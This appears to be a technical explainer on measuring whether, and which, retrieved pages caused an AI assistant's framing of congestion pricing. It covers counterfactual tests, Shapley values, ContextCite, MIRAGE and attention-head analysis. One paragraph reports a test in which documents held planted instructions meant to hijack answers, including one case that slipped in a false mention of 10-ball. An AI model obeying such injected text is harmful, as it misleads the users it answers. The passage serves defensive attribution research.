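| 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 | Undetermined: too few answers |

Even when the verdict is "learned", the pages may have some effect. With 29 framed answers without search and 30 with the original pages, the interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.22. The limits on the probability of necessity are more informative here. They put the share of framed answers that needed the pages at between 3% and 37%, so most would have had the frame anyway. When the count rises from 18 without search to 32 with the original pages, the share is between 44% and 69%, so neither cause alone is a good explanation.

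The opposite pages are most useful when a model and its sources agree. If the counts are 28 without search and 30 with the original pages, an investigator might rule out the pages as a cause because removing them makes almost no difference. But if opposite pages cut the count to 6, the model clearly follows what it reads on this subject, so the original pages might have been enough to produce the frame even though the model didn't need them.

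If pages on an unrelated topic such as gardening produce the cost-to-drivers frame as often as pages about congestion pricing do, the slant of the pages can't be causing it. The message that introduces the pages may be affecting the answer, or the model may write differently whenever its prompt contains a long text. The investigator should rewrite that message and repeat the test before attributing the frame to the sources.

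Each verdict applies to pages A to E as a set, and finding out which of them was responsible takes further tests.

### Common problems with the test

Without search, an assistant may refuse to answer or say that it needs current information. Suppose 10 of the 40 closed-book answers are refusals. Counting them as unframed gives a rate of 8 in 40, or 20%, while leaving them out gives 8 in 30, or 27%. The most cautious choice is to assume that all 10 would have had the frame, which gives 18 in 40, or 45%. The effect of the pages then falls to 0.25, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.46. The interval is still above zero, but the evidence for an effect is much weaker.

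Closed-book answers may also be shorter, so a count of how often they mention cost would be lower even if the emphasis were the same. A rule based on which effect comes first is less sensitive to length. The investigator can also ask for about 100 words in all four conditions.

An assistant's hidden system prompt might tell it to rely on search results whenever search is on, so switching search off could remove an instruction as well as the pages. Pasting the pages into the message avoids this, but the model may treat text from a user differently from text from a search tool. Asking the question another 40 times with live search on can show whether that matters. If the frame appears in roughly 70% of those answers too, the pasted pages are probably a fair substitute for live results. A developer can write the system prompt so that nothing in it is hidden, but the result may then not apply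 to the public chatbot.

Search results also change, so if nobody saved the pages, the investigator may not be sure what the assistant read. Law and medicine have a similar problem when nobody knows whether a person was exposed to the suspected cause. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) handles this by multiplying the probability of causation, which is essentially the probability of necessity, by the probability that the exposure occurred, given the outcome. If there is an 80% chance that the assistant read these pages, given that its answer has the frame, the lower limit falls from 71% to 57%.

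Small samples give imprecise estimates, even of large effects. With 10 answers in each condition and the same rates of 0.70 and 0.20, the interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.12 to 0.88. Smaller effects need more answers to detect. If the pages raised the rate from 0.20 to 0.40, an investigator would need about 80 answers in each condition for a four-in-five chance that the interval excludes zero.

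A vague coding rule can make an effect appear where there is none. If the rule is "the answer is negative about the policy", a coder who suspects that the pages influenced the answers may judge some more strictly than others. Hiding which condition each answer came from helps, but citations would reveal it, so the investigator should delete them first. Figures such as the 12 per cent fall in traffic may also reveal that the model had pages, and deleting those would change the answer. Because the condition can't always be hidden, it helps to have two people code 20 practice answers separately and rewrite the rule if they often disagree. They should do this before the main test, because someone who adjusts the rule after seeing the results can make it support almost any conclusion.

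A computed similarity score is a poor substitute for a rule when comparing answers, because it can miss differences in their conclusions. Yun and colleagues also compared answers to oppositely worded questions, such as whether a treatment works or does not work. The cosine similarity in meaning between these answers was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than between two answers to the same question, but in every model they reached the same conclusion less often.

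### Testing what the model already knows

The closed-book count in the example shows how often one frame appears, but not how the model frames the other 32 answers. Those might nearly all share a different frame, or they might have nothing in common. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that can distinguish these cases. They write 20 versions of a question, collect 100 answers in total without giving the model any documents, and look at how the answers are distributed.

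For a question with three options, the method has four steps:

1. Test whether more than half of the responses are invalid, such as refusals. If so, the knowledge is "absent".
2. Test whether the valid answers look like random guesses. If they do, the knowledge is also absent.
3. Look for two options that stand out from the third. If no pair fits the answers better than guessing does, the knowledge is again absent.
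4. Test whether the model clearly prefers one of those two options. If it does, its knowledge is "consistent", and otherwise it is "conflicting".

Consistent and conflicting knowledge each count as correct if the preferred options include the right answer, and wrong if they don't. Absent knowledge is the fifth status.

The method looks at the pattern of answers because different patterns can have the same score on a single measure of uncertainty. A model that splits its answers 45%, 45% and 10% has two leading answers, while one that splits them 60%, 20% and 20% has only one. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 1.37 for both.

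Framing has no correct answer, so only the consistent, conflicting and absent categories apply. Suppose that, of the 40 closed-book answers, 26 open with the benefits to the city, 8 with the cost to drivers and 6 with neither. The method would classify this as a consistent preference for the benefits frame, which the original pages then overcame. A split of 18, 18 and 4 would count as conflicting, and the pages might have needed only a small effect to determine the frame. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier studies consistent with this idea, in which uncertain models tended to follow documents.

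The paper's own experiments covered nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Adding documents made consistent correct knowledge more common in every model and on all four sets of questions, although it sometimes led a model to guess. But every set of documents supported the right answer, so the results don't show how one-sided pages would affect a model with conflicting frames. In a trial with one model, the classifications became stable only at about 100 answers, so 40 answers are rather weak evidence of what a model has learned.

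### The closed-book answer has its own framing

The closed-book rate of 20% is a baseline for the comparison, and there is no reason to treat it as the right rate. Framings that a model learns in training can influence readers even when the facts are accurate. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 1,912 people, published in *PNAS Nexus* as *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*.

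Each person read summaries of two events in US history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote one version with a default prompt to act as a historian and teacher, and two with prompts that gave it liberal or conservative opinions. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

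| Summary | Average opinion of readers |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal prompt | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative prompt | 3.36 |

The default summaries moved opinions in the liberal direction, compared with Wikipedia, about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did. Shu and colleagues attribute this to latent bias, a leaning the model acquired in training. They report that GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing for a wide range of similar events, and when given a simpler prompt that didn't mention a historian.

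The overall effect on readers was small, at 0.14 standard deviations. It is also less secure than it appears, because the default summaries had no significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when Shu and colleagues analyzed each group separately. Wikipedia also has its own framing, so the experiment shows a difference between the two texts but not which was closer to neutral.

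In the congestion example, the effect of 0.50 measures how far the pages moved the answers from the model's learned framing, not from a fair account. If training had left the model with a strong tendency to call the fee a tax, balanced pages might lower the rate from 70% to 20%. The effect would be just as large, and the pages would still have caused it, but readers might well consider the new answers an improvement.

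### The wording of the question as a rival cause

The four-condition test asks the same question in every condition, so the question's wording can't explain a difference between conditions. But the wording could still be the main reason the frame appears at all, especially if the frame is already common in closed-book answers.

In *Framing QA*, the study of question wording mentioned at the start, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hint in the question affects accuracy. On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, the nine models were right 55 to 62% of the time. When the question named the right option, as in "Is this a courts question?", accuracy rose to between 70 and 90%. When it named a wrong option, accuracy fell for seven models and rose by one or two percentage points for the other two.

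No model answered every yes-or-no version of any question correctly. This was a strict test, because each question had about 63 versions and a single mistake was enough to fail it. But the software always picked the most probable token, so random variation can't explain the inconsistency.

When a neutral question came with a misleading premise, one that pointed to the wrong answer, the models were right 67 to 85% of the time, compared with 28 to 61% when the question itself named a wrong option. The models also scored higher with misleading premises than with no premise. Perhaps the premises drew attention to useful details, in which case they weren't a very good test of misleading information.

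The medical experiment by Yun and colleagues is closer to how a search-using assistant works, because the models received the same trial summaries however the question was worded. Answers to oppositely worded questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for identically worded questions. Opposite wording reduced agreement by about four percentage points, a much smaller effect than the differences between repeated runs. Plain and technical language gave similar results.

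The four-point figure may understate the effect in practice, because Yun and colleagues chose the documents themselves. In live search, a question's wording can also change which pages the model reads. Some of their question pairs also ask different things. "Do any studies show that this treatment is good?" and "Do any studies show that it is harmful?" can both have the answer "yes", so not every difference between the answers is a fault.

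A prompt's wording also affects how much of a learned slant appears. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tested the company's models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and found that they stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The models often showed this bias by covering one side more fully, which involves emphasis and omission as much as stance. Although OpenAI was assessing its own models, the result is a good reason to collect closed-book answers using the user's exact wording.

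An investigator can separate the effect of the question's wording from the effect of the pages by running the test with a loaded and a plain version of the question. Suppose the loaded version, "Is the driver tax good for cities?", produces the frame in 20 of 40 answers without search and 34 of 40 with the original pages, while the plain version produces it in 8 of 40 and 28 of 40. The loaded wording alone then raises the rate by 0.30 and the pages alone raise it by 0.50, but together they raise it by 0.65, which is less than the sum of 0.80. Some answers would have had the frame with either one, so the two causes don't have separate shares that add up to the total increase.

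Earlier messages in a conversation are also part of the wording. Yun and colleagues tested four-message conversations in which the user kept suggesting the same view of the treatment, for example by mentioning a friend's good or bad experience with it. The gap in agreement was 7.7 percentage points in these conversations and 3.0 for single questions, and it grew over the conversation in most models. If the suspicious answer came after several messages, every run of the test needs to include them.

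## Finding which source moved which sentence or word

The comparison in the last section can show that pages A to E together caused the cost-to-drivers frame, but not which page was responsible. To find that out, an investigator has to change one part of the search results at a time.

### Removing one page at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, measures how far the frame's rate falls in new answers collected without a given page. It fails when either of two pages is enough to produce the effect. Suppose page A, page B or both together raise the rate from 0.20 to 0.70, while pages C, D and E have no effect. Removing only A or only B leaves the rate at 0.70, so leave-one-out gives both pages a score of zero, even though removing them together would lower the rate to 0.20.

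This kind of overlap is common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents such as financial reports, which often state a figure in a chart and repeat it in the text. In 19.5% of the questions from one benchmark and 28% from another, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place the benchmark listed as its source. They then selected questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly, and asked them again with parts of the document hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 29 such questions. It still answered 86% of them correctly when they hid only the listed place, but 31% when they hid every copy they knew of.

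For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 94% and 53%. The model may have known or guessed the facts behind the 53%, or the search may have missed a copy. Reviewers found copies in a few documents that supposedly had none.

Yuan and colleagues point out that removing one copy of a fact tests whether the model needed that copy, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depended on the fact. Neither test identifies which copy the model used. Five search results about the same policy probably overlap at least as much as the pages of a financial report, so an investigator should look for pages that share the suspicious wording and also remove them as a group.

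### Dividing the credit between pages

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on game theory by Lloyd Shapley, gives overlapping pages a score above zero. Imagine adding the pages to the prompt one by one and noting how much each raises the frame's rate when it arrives. A page's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

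Here n is the number of pages, π is an order of the pages, P is the set of pages before page i in that order, and v is the frame's rate with a given set of pages.

Whichever of pages A and B comes first raises the rate by 0.50, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0.50 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Pages C, D and E have a value of zero. The values add up to 0.50, the full effect of the pages.

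However, pages that behave quite differently can have the same Shapley values:

| Pages in the prompt with C, D and E | Rate if either page is enough | Rate if each page adds a share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both pages have a value of 0.25 in both columns, even though removing page A changes nothing if either page is enough and halves the effect if each page adds a share. The two cases differ in the interaction between the pages, which is the rise in the rate with both pages minus the sum of the rises with each page alone. The interaction is −0.50 if either page is enough (0.50 − 0.50 − 0.50) and 0 if each adds a share (0.50 − 0.25 − 0.25). *SPEX* (2025) estimates such interactions for inputs with too many parts to test every combination. On long inputs, its predictions matched the model's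 behavior significantly better than those of methods that score each part separately.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a source should get no credit for repeating another. They imagine someone asking three people the way to a café. The first says to turn left, the second repeats this and the third says to turn right. If the person turns left, they argue, the first adviser should get the credit and the second almost none, because splitting it would suggest that two independent sources had agreed.

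Their score, RISE, measures how much each item helps predict the output when you already know all the other items. But the first adviser adds nothing once you have heard the second, and they show that exact duplicates both score zero. If pages A and B were copies, RISE would miss them just as leave-one-out does. The result for duplicates also contradicts their claim that adding a redundant item leaves the other scores unchanged, since adding a copy of page A would reduce page A's score to zero.

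Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the rate for every combination of pages. Five pages have 32 combinations, so with 40 answers for each, an investigator needs 1,280 answers, compared with 240 for leave-one-out. With ten pages, the Shapley values would require 40,960 answers. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

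An investigator who suspects pages A and B can keep the other three in every prompt and test only the four combinations in the table, which takes 160 answers. If either page alone is enough, the 95% interval for each Shapley value would run from about 0.11 to 0.39, so the estimate of how much each page contributed would still be rough.

### ContextCite

Five pages may contain a hundred sentences, and testing every combination of those is impossible. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates each sentence's influence from a small number of random removals:

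1. Split the pages into sentences and choose a statement in the answer to explain, such as "Congestion pricing is in effect a tax on drivers."
2. Make 32 versions of the prompt, removing each sentence from each version with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, compute the probability of the original statement. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. Convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
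5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets many of the weights to zero.
6. Use the weights as the scores.

The linear model is

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

where d is the number of sentences, v_i is 1 if sentence i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, w_i is its weight, and b is a constant. A weight of 2 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about 7.4.

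A small number of versions can be enough because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, but two of them explained most of the changes in the answer's probability.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on question answering and news summaries. They measured how far a statement's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. Using 32 versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. The sentences it picked were also more influential than those picked by Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values.

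In another test, documents contained planted instructions meant to hijack the answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one of the misses, the question was about a Japanese pool player and the planted instruction was to talk about 10-ball, a type of pool. The answer stayed much the same except for a false mention of 10-ball, and ContextCite ranked the planted text among the top three sentences but not first. A biased web page usually changes an answer in a similarly subtle way, so ContextCite would probably be less accurate at tracing framing to its source than it was in this test.

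Running the method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the same 32 versions can be used for every sentence in the answer. The investigator also needs the probability that the model assigns to a text they choose. That is easy to get from an open model, but Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't provide the probabilities needed for this kind of comparison. Someone investigating a commercial chatbot has to collect new answers instead.

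### Repeated facts and prior knowledge

Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. The congestion example illustrates this if pages A and B are treated as two sources and the statement has a probability of 0.20 with neither and 0.70 with either or both. The log-odds are then −1.39 and 0.85, a difference of 2.23. Without the LASSO penalty, the best linear fit gives each page a weight of 1.12, half of the difference. It predicts probabilities of 0.30 with neither page, 0.57 with one and 0.80 with both.

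Unlike leave-one-out, ContextCite detects the influence of both pages, but its scores wrongly imply that a second page makes the statement more likely. The researchers recommend setting aside a few of the random versions and checking whether the fitted model predicts them. Predictions as far off as these would be a reason not to trust the scores.

Later methods have mostly reduced the computation needed for such scores. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out with approximations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and needs less computation than running the model once. In tests, using its scores to cut irrelevant passages from a prompt improved answers more than using scores from a method that, like ContextCite, fits a model to 32 random removals.

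Other researchers have found problems that extra speed does not solve. Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three similar methods on cybersecurity questions, each with six relevant passages. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from all six. Removing it from the set lost only 7%, presumably because the other passages contained much of the same information.

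They then trained each model on the source of three of the six passages and ran the methods again. Agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the four methods, including ContextCite, gave lower scores after training. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a fault, but a lower score may be correct if the goal is to find what caused an answer, because a model that has learned a fact needs the page less.

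They also used the scores to guess which passages came from the model's training data. The guesses were right about half the time, no better than chance.

Abbas and colleagues found a similar weakness using the false-number test described earlier. For Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507 (chance is 0.5) at identifying whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory.

### Scoring a single word

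A score for a whole sentence can hide the word that carries the frame. To examine one token, an investigator can compare its probability with and without the pages, while keeping the question and the earlier part of the answer the same:

$$\Delta_t = \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid C, X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Suppose that after "Congestion pricing is in effect a", the probability of "tax" is 0.60 with the pages and 0.05 without them. The pages made "tax" twelve times as probable, which is a log-ratio of ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If "London" appears later as an example, with a probability of 0.30 with the pages and 0.27 without them, its log-ratio is only 0.11, so the pages barely affected that word. Some decoding methods use the same contrast to change how much a model relies on its context.

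Token probabilities multiply, so the log-ratios of the tokens in a sentence add up to the log-ratio of the whole sentence. Averaging them would dilute the effect. If the pages affected only "tax" in a sentence of twelve tokens, the average would be 0.21.

Abbas and colleagues found that they could better tell whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory by examining the right word than by examining the whole sentence. Their test measured how much the model's probabilities changed with and without the passages. Averaged over six models, this comparison scored 0.79 at the disputed number and 0.67 over the whole sentence. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.61. But the researchers knew which number to examine because they had chosen it for their test. When they instead scored every number in one model's answers, the result fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

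The contrast is also a better measure of what a model can write without the pages than of whether it used them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. A log-ratio near zero for "London" would therefore mean that the model was likely to write "London" even without the pages, not that it wrote the word without using them.

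### Tracing a word to a passage

A high log-ratio for "tax" shows that the pages together made the word more probable, but not which passage did so. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe, a method that looks for both the affected words and the parts of the context that affected them. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, which adapts PECoRe to answers based on retrieved documents.

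MIRAGE first measures how far the documents changed the model's probabilities for every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{ctx}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{no\text{-}ctx}}) = \sum_{w} P_{\mathrm{ctx}}(w)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathrm{ctx}}(w)}{P_{\mathrm{no\text{-}ctx}}(w)}$$

The divergence is the average of the log-ratios for all tokens w, weighted by their probabilities with the documents. If the documents leave the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged, the divergence is 1.14 at "tax" and only 0.002 at "London".

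MIRAGE then selects the tokens whose divergence is more than one standard deviation above the answer's average, or above a threshold set with labelled examples. The first rule is convenient, but because it is relative to the answer's average, it could still select a few words when the documents had almost no influence on the answer.

For each selected token, MIRAGE finds the one that the model would have preferred without the documents. For "tax", this might be "fee". It then puts the documents back and calculates how sensitive the difference between the two probabilities is to each token in the documents:

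$$a_j = \big\lVert \nabla_j \big(p(\text{tax}) - p(\text{fee})\big) \big\rVert_2$$

The gradient ∇_j describes how the difference would change if the list of numbers representing token j changed slightly. MIRAGE keeps the tokens with the highest scores, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. In the congestion example, the word "tax" on pages A and B would probably score highly.

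But the score is the length of the gradient, which is never negative, so a word that makes "fee" more probable can score as highly as one that makes "tax" more probable. A page could therefore be cited for "tax" even though it made "tax" less likely.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements on 1,144 test examples in five languages. The two agreed 83.4% of the time when MIRAGE used the relative rule, and 86.7% when it used a threshold based on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model reached 84.2% with machine translation into English and 68.0% without it. Qi and colleagues also tested longer answers to questions from Reddit, using an entailment model to judge the citations. On a scale from 0 to 100, MIRAGE's citations for Zephyr 7B scored 45.6, and the model's own citations scored 30.6. For Llama 2 7B, the difference was small (27.6 for MIRAGE and 26.0 for the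 model's own).

These results show that MIRAGE is good at finding documents that support an answer, but not that it finds the documents that caused the model to give that answer, because both the human annotators and the entailment model judged support.

The difference matters in one of the examples, where a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad could prevent false alarms. The document it cited actually explained that a code can stop the siren after a false alarm. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the model may well have written the sentence because it misread the document, in which case a contributive method should have cited it.

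*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) introduced ARC-JSD, which removes one sentence of the context at a time and measures how far the probabilities for the original answer change. It measures the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that gives the same result whichever distribution comes first, and attributes the answer to the sentence whose removal causes the largest change. This avoids gradients, but as in any leave-one-out method, two sentences that both call the fee a "driver tax" could each get a low score. Using Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of another measure may not help much. Abbas and colleagues compared probabilities with and without all the passages, and at the disputed number it separated the claims no better than their own measure.

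### What these scores miss in a frame

An answer can frame a policy through the order of its facts, without using any loaded words. The answer in the example mentions the $10 charge before the fall in traffic, and no single token contains that order. The first words of a sentence may show part of the effect, for example if the pages make "Entering the city centre" a more likely opening than "Traffic in the city centre". Omissions are even harder to trace, because the methods score words in the answer and an omitted fact has no words to score. An investigator could add a sentence stating the omitted fact and compare its probability with and without the pages, but only if they already know which fact is missing.

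Early words also affect later ones. Suppose the answer's first sentence calls the fee a tax and a later sentence calls it a burden. Once the model has written "tax", it might be almost as likely to write "burden" without the pages as with them. "Burden" would then have a log-ratio near zero, even though the pages influenced it indirectly by leading the model to write "tax".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with the sentences "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so their method may not trace it to any source, even though the birth year came from the context. An investigator can trace the first framed sentence to the pages, then delete it from the answer and see whether the later wording becomes less likely.

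Every score in this section that uses the original answer is also limited because it measures how strongly the context supports that exact text, not what the model would write if pages were removed. Suppose that removing pages A and B lowers the probability of "a tax on drivers" from 0.60 to 0.05 but raises that of "a burden on drivers" from 0.05 to 0.55. The word scores would show a large effect, but the model would still present the policy as a cost to drivers almost as often as before. The coding rule in the four-condition comparison counts both phrases, so applying it to newly generated answers would show little change in framing.

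Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. A page on congestion pricing could change meaning in the same way if it lost the sentence that introduces an opponent's argument before the page rejects it.

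### Editing the pages

Removing a page removes both its facts and its wording, so it can't show which of the two caused a frame. An edited-page test avoids this problem by using reworded copies, like those suggested in the last section. It also works with commercial chatbots, because it requires only their answers.

In the congestion example, an investigator could replace "driver tax" with "congestion charge" on pages A and B, then collect 40 answers for each combination of original and edited pages. Suppose these are the results:

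| Version of pages A and B | Answers with the cost-to-drivers frame | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both original | 28 of 40 | 0.70 |
| Only A edited | 27 of 40 | 0.675 |
| Only B edited | 28 of 40 | 0.70 |
| Both edited | 12 of 40 | 0.30 |

Editing one page makes almost no difference, because the other still contains the phrase. Editing both lowers the rate of framed answers by 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.60. The facts and the number of pages stay the same, so the phrase must account for much of the effect. The formula for the probability of necessity in the last section implies that at least 57% of the framed answers would not have been framed that way without the phrase.

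With both pages edited, the rate is still 0.10 above the closed-book rate of 0.20. This difference may come from which facts the pages include or from their order, but its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.29, so it may also be chance. A further round could test the effect of order separately by moving the fall in traffic to the top of each page without changing the wording.

An edit to a source can easily miss copies of the original wording. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, the first version of the software replaced numbers in each passage's text but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have "2029" in its text, and a model that took "2016" from the title would seem to have answered from memory. Depending on the model, the original number was still visible in a title or in the question in 31 to 95% of the cases first labelled as memory. Correcting this roughly halved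 the measured rates of answering from memory. Someone who edits out "driver tax" should also check the headlines, captions, web addresses and the user's question.

An edit can also change a fact by accident. For instance, the law may treat taxes and charges differently, and a page might say "tax" because a court classified the fee as one, so changing the word to "charge" would make the page wrong. Someone other than the editor should list the facts in both versions and compare them. The investigator can also write two versions of the edit and see whether they give similar results, to check that clumsy wording isn't causing the effect.

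Edits can also help separate the effects of two pages that share a phrase, which removal can't do. An investigator could leave "driver tax" on page A and change it to "motorist levy" on page B, collect 40 answers, then swap the terms and collect 40 more. Suppose "tax" appears in 24 answers and "levy" in 6 before the swap, and "tax" in 18 and "levy" in 12 after it. Page A's term appears in 24 + 12 = 36 of the 80 answers, and page B's in 6 + 18 = 24. The swap balances out the model's preference for the word "tax", so this would be weak evidence that the model copies page A's wording more often. It wouldn't show which page the original phrase came from, because both pages used the same words before the edits.

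## Reading the origin of a statement from the model's internal activity

Every test so far has involved changing what a model reads and looking at what it writes. Someone with the model's weights can also examine the computation in between. If the model processes the word "tax" differently when copying it from page A than when recalling it from training, they might be able to use that difference to identify the word's source in an existing answer, without collecting 160 new ones.

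### Layers, attention heads and feed-forward blocks

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and each head computes weights that set how much it takes from each of them. A feed-forward block then changes each token's hidden state separately. Earlier research suggests that these blocks hold much of the factual knowledge a model learns in training. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

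The hidden state of token i after layer ℓ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where a is what the attention heads add and m is what the feed-forward block adds. Because each contribution is a separate term in a sum, a researcher can delete or replace one of them and see how the answer changes.

### Context heads and memory heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave a model prompts that contradicted what it had learned in training. A typical prompt stated that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false sentence, so the answer "Paris" came from training and "Rome" came from the prompt.

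They first deleted the contributions of feed-forward and attention blocks in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a few layers at a time. Deleting feed-forward blocks made a large difference only in the early layers. Deleting attention made the most difference in the middle and late layers, at the final token. A likely explanation is that early feed-forward blocks add learned information to words such as "France", and later attention heads carry an answer to the point where the model writes its next word.

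The researchers then stopped the final token from attending to particular words. When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", hiding "Rome" from that token made "Paris" more probable. But hiding "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less probable, so the model was recalling the right answer partly by attending to a word in the sentence that contradicted that answer. A model can therefore attend closely to a page while answering from what it learned in training.

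To find the heads responsible, they used a method called path patching. They made a copy of the prompt with a placeholder in place of "Rome" and recorded the output of every head on both versions. Then they ran the original prompt again with one head's output replaced by its output from the copy. In the capital example, that head's score is

$$S_h = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{swapped}}$$

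A high score means that the head favors the answer in the prompt, which makes it a "context head". A similar calculation finds "memory heads", which favor the learned answer. Finally, they switched off the heads that worked against one source or the other:

| Model | Learned answers, before and after switching off heads that oppose them | Answers from the prompt, before and after switching off heads that oppose them |
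|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |
| Average of eight models | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |

This is good causal evidence, because changing the heads changed the answers, but the effect carries over unevenly to other facts. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about capitals. When they switched off the same heads on questions about continents, the share of learned answers rose from 30.9% to 90.5% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% in GPT-2 XL. They also warn that the heads may have other functions, and they did not measure what a model loses without them.

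In a side experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL both a true sentence and a false one about a country's capital. The model gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it was now copying the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it from the country's name. So an answer may have come from a page even if it matches the closed-book answer. If the assistant calls congestion pricing a tax both with and without search, it might be copying the word from page A when it searches and recalling it when it doesn't.

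### Losing what the model has read

Retrieved pages are usually longer than a one-sentence false claim such as "Rome is the capital of France," and they are more often correct. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied this more ordinary situation in *ReDeEP* by running Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved text. People had labelled each answer as truthful or hallucinated, with "hallucinated" meaning that the answer contradicted the retrieved text or went beyond it.

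The researchers used two scores. For each attention head, they took the 10% of context tokens with the most weight and measured how similar their final hidden states were to that of the token being generated. For each feed-forward block, they converted the hidden state before and after the block into next-token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. They then measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were:

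$$\mathcal{P}_n^{\ell} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\mathrm{mid},\ell}) \,\|\, q(x_n^{\ell})\big)$$

Here x^mid and x are the hidden states of token n before and after the block in layer ℓ, q converts them to probabilities, and JSD is Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure used in ARC-JSD.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The heads most closely associated with hallucination were often "copying heads", which reproduce tokens from the context, but the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). Feed-forward blocks in the later layers changed the probabilities more when the answer was hallucinated.

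To test for causation, the researchers added noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplified the suspect feed-forward blocks. Both changes affected the model's loss, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, significantly more than the same changes to other heads and blocks. They concluded that hallucinations arise more because the model loses information the heads retrieved as it generates the answer than because the heads fail to attend to the relevant text.

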